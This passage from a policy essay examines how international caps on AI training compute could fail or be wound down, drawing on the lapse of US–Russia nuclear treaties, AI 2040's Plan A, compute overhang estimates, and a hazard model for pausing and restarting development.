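A joint project would reduce the pressure to cut corners, because its members would no longer have to compete with one another. They would still need rules on when to slow down and when to continue, so they would face the problem of relaxation conditions again within a new institution. A joint project would also require more cooperation than a cap, and Finke doubts that governments would willingly create a body that might become more powerful than any one of them.

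He assumes that everyone outside the project stays under the original limits. A joint project can therefore replace a cap that has already failed only by producing defences against models that others train. It makes more sense as a way to leave a cap that still works.

#### Warning each other

A narrower agreement could require governments to tell each other where large data centres are and what their most advanced systems can do. Barnett recommends this as an early diplomatic step, but it would also be useful after a cap failed. The United States and China have already discussed notifying each other of serious AI incidents.

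Officials need to count chips and FLOP to enforce a cap, but they also need to know what is happening inside companies to give useful warnings. Barnett would make companies report capabilities, incidents and chip stocks, and would protect employees who reveal problems. Governments could add outside audits or permanent inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Warnings may also backfire, because a government that learns its rival is a month away from automating AI research might speed up its own work instead of objecting. Still, a notification system is the only replacement that the parties could adopt within months, and all the others need the same information. The parties should set it up while the cap still works and they have inspectors to check the reports.

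### When a major party leaves

The American–Russian nuclear treaties offer the best record of what survives when an agreement between rivals breaks down.

| Treaty | In force | Limit on strategic warheads | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I | December 1994 to December 2009 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Moscow Treaty | June 2003 to February 2011 | 1,700 to 2,200 by the end of 2012 | None of its own |
| New START | February 2011 to February 2026 | 1,550 deployed | Up to 18 a year, but none after March 2020 |

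The treaties counted warheads by different rules, so the limits are not strictly comparable.

Presidents Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty in 2002. It was very short and set a lower limit than START I, but it had no means of checking compliance. The two governments relied on START I's inspections, and when that treaty expired in December 2009, they had not agreed on a replacement. They promised to continue in the spirit of START I while they negotiated, but for 14 months neither could inspect the other's weapons.

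New START restored inspections and the exchange of data, and it let either party leave on three months' notice. Russia and the United States paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation instead of leaving, although the treaty had no provision for suspension. The United States called the suspension legally invalid but could not reverse it, and then withheld data of its own.

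Russia said it would stay within the numerical limits and continue to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States also said it would observe the limits. Satellites could still count missile silos and bombers, but not the warheads on each missile. In a January 2025 report, the State Department could no longer confirm that Russia had stayed below the warhead limit throughout the previous year.

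In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal agreement to keep the limits, and Trump called for a new, modernised treaty instead of an extension. Later that month Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. The United States has also wanted to include China, which has refused to join such talks while its arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

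The legal limits, inspections and regular data exchanges have therefore lapsed. Launch notifications had a better chance of surviving because they never depended on New START. A compute agreement could copy this by putting its chip register, data centre declarations and incident warnings into a separate protocol with a longer term. A government that left the cap would then remain in the protocol unless it decided to leave that too.

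Informal promises to respect the old limits would be weaker for compute than for nuclear weapons. A country needs weeks or months to load many more warheads onto its missiles, and others might notice. But a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, and once inspectors have gone, a promise about training runs is almost impossible to check. The parties could instead promise not to build data centres above a certain size, since satellites can detect them and construction takes months.

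### Plan A and compute overhang

The end of an agreement is more dangerous if chips have accumulated while it was in force. This buildup, called a compute overhang, permits a sudden jump when the limit ends. Even chips that have served customers for years can contribute to it, because their owners can then switch them to research immediately.

Plan A, from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, shows how large an overhang might become. *AI 2040* recommends the plan but does not predict it. Under the plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its creators think people can slow the development of superintelligence but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The two governments' 2029 deal is followed by a pause from 2035 to 2040. During the pause, according to Gan's summary of the terms, both countries declare their compute, inspectors count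 chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines what happens if the deal breaks down. The plan holds back software from about 2030, while the stock of compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, about five times as fast. On that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year with the compute available in 2030 would take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day if it broke down in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

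A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some research steps have to happen one after another. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, more chips won't shorten it. The factor of 600 is therefore better treated as an upper limit. But even a tenfold speedup would compress a year of research into about five weeks, far too short for two governments to negotiate a new agreement.

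Forbidden algorithms can also accumulate. Under Plan A, researchers publish new algorithms, and the countries jointly decide which are too dangerous to use. A government that broke the agreement could use all the forbidden ones at once.

#### How the plan handles a breach

The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other kept sending permission.

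Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat to destroy a violator's data centres. If China discovered an American breach and destroyed American data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return. Fear of retaliation, which prevents a first strike in nuclear deterrence, would here discourage a government from punishing a violation. A few days of hesitation might be enough for the violator to win. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent a quick recovery.

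Forethought tentatively favors halting the hardware buildup and letting software improve slowly. The parties could then add chips later if they needed them, whereas nobody would want to destroy existing chips. The main drawbacks are that software leaks more easily to secret projects, and that large models which reason in readable text are probably easier to supervise than smaller ones which don't. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges uncertainty about secret projects in *Additional research for Plan A*.

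The build-up would also change the balance of power. According to Forethought, China's share of the world's compute would rise from 8 per cent before the deal to 20 per cent in 2040, while the American share would fall from 80 to 35 per cent. American officials who expected the deal to fail would have good reason to withdraw from it early.

#### Who decides to restart

In the scenario, the pause ends in 2040, but two real governments would have to agree by then that a restart was safe. The plan has no formal procedure for such decisions. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while people use it. Chinese regulators approve it, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi accepts a ban that applies to both countries. In general, the countries ban practices "generally agreed to be unsafe by a majority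 of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)", according to a passage of the plan quoted in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*.

The critic argues that agreements are supposed to limit this sort of bargaining, and that neither government would make its economy vulnerable to a rival without knowing how they would settle disputes. But Beijing may reject a procedure that Washington accepts. A co-author of the plan replied that the group had considered more structure, that transparency and case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the present situation, and that the group would welcome a better proposal.

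This reply is fair for discoveries that nobody can foresee, but less convincing for the restart, which the parties know from the beginning they will have to decide on. One country will almost certainly want to restart earlier than the other, and by then both will have far more chips than when they signed. The treaty should at least specify who assesses whether a restart is safe, how each government votes, and what limits apply while they disagree. The most realistic rule for a first agreement is probably to continue the pause until both governments approve the first increase, and to publish an independent assessment before they vote.

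### The case for restarting slowly

An overhang is not necessarily harmful. Gan's model divides the danger into two parts. One builds up each month that an AI system of a given capability is in use, and the other comes with each step to a stronger system. A developer that restarts with more compute spends fewer months at the most dangerous levels.

Suppose the developer pauses for 12 months at the start and safety research achieves nothing. Its compute doubles every six months, so it restarts with four times as much and initially advances twice as fast as it otherwise would have. Gan adds the monthly risks up into a cumulative hazard H, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of

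P = 1 − e^(−H)

The wait adds 0.028 to H, but the faster advance afterwards removes 0.201, so the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 per cent. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises that probability, because the developer then waits with a more dangerous model.

The result depends on the assumption that a step to a stronger model is equally dangerous at any speed. Gan acknowledges that a rapid catch-up could add risk if this assumption is wrong. In this example, the steps account for half of the original hazard, or 0.693, so making them 25 per cent more dangerous would cancel the net saving of 0.173. After the pause, the developer advances at least 35 per cent faster at every level, so the pause would do more harm than good if the danger of each step rose in proportion to the speed.

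Nobody knows how the danger from AI depends on the speed of its development. But people need time to test a model, understand a bad result and decide what to do, and more chips don't help much with deciding. A drafter should therefore assume that a sudden restart of development adds risk.

#### Using less of the available compute

The developer can avoid the jump by using a smaller share of its compute for research after the pause. To follow its original path after a delay of τ months, it needs only the share

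x = x0 × 2^(−τ/6)

where x0 is its original share. After one year, half of its compute becomes one-eighth. After five years at the same growth rate, it would be only about 0.05 per cent. Under Plan A, compute grows more slowly between 2035 and 2040, perhaps tenfold in all, and a share of half would fall to about 5 per cent. The rest can serve customers or support safety research.

In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause with more safety research leaves a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the developer then returns to its original pace. If the developer instead resumes with its full research share, the chance is 20 per cent. The comparison is not exact because the second pause also starts six weeks later.

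The most cautious version uses all compute for safety for a year, and all spare compute for safety after that. This leaves a 2 per cent risk, but customers receive no service for 30 months. Customers lose less in another version, which spends 7.5 months on safety alone and then divides compute into 21 per cent for development, 40 per cent for safety and 39 per cent for customers. It leaves an 8 per cent risk, and customers lose 4.1 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

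Gan's developer also obeys the rules and has no active rival. In an agreement between two countries, each would be tempted to use more of its spare compute than the other. Inspectors would have to check how much compute is used for research, not just the size of each training run, because a developer could otherwise run thousands of permitted experiments at once. They could probably distinguish training from serving customers, but Gan notes that safety research is harder to distinguish from capabilities research.

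#### A schedule for raising the limits

The parties could triple the threshold every six months. If it started at 10^24 FLOP and first rose on the day of the restart, the fifth increase, two years later, would take it past 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, developers using 10^26 FLOP would by then have the equivalent of 900 times the original threshold. The parties should account for both effects when they choose the size and timing of the increases.

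Total research compute should start at the level in use when the pause began, however many chips the countries have installed since. It could then rise on the same schedule as the threshold. The parties should lift bans on algorithms separately, because a method that is harmless in a small run may be dangerous in a large one.

Before each increase, the independent body should test models trained since the last increase and publish the results. Either government could delay the increase by six months if it explained its objection in writing. A second delay for the same reason should require new evidence, so that neither government can keep the agreement in force indefinitely through repeated delays.

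Scher and colleagues propose introducing their agreement in stages, and the parties could also end it in stages. They could relax the research restrictions and the training threshold first, while inspectors still monitored the large data centres. They should end the chip register last, because without it they could not restore the limits if a later model proved dangerous.
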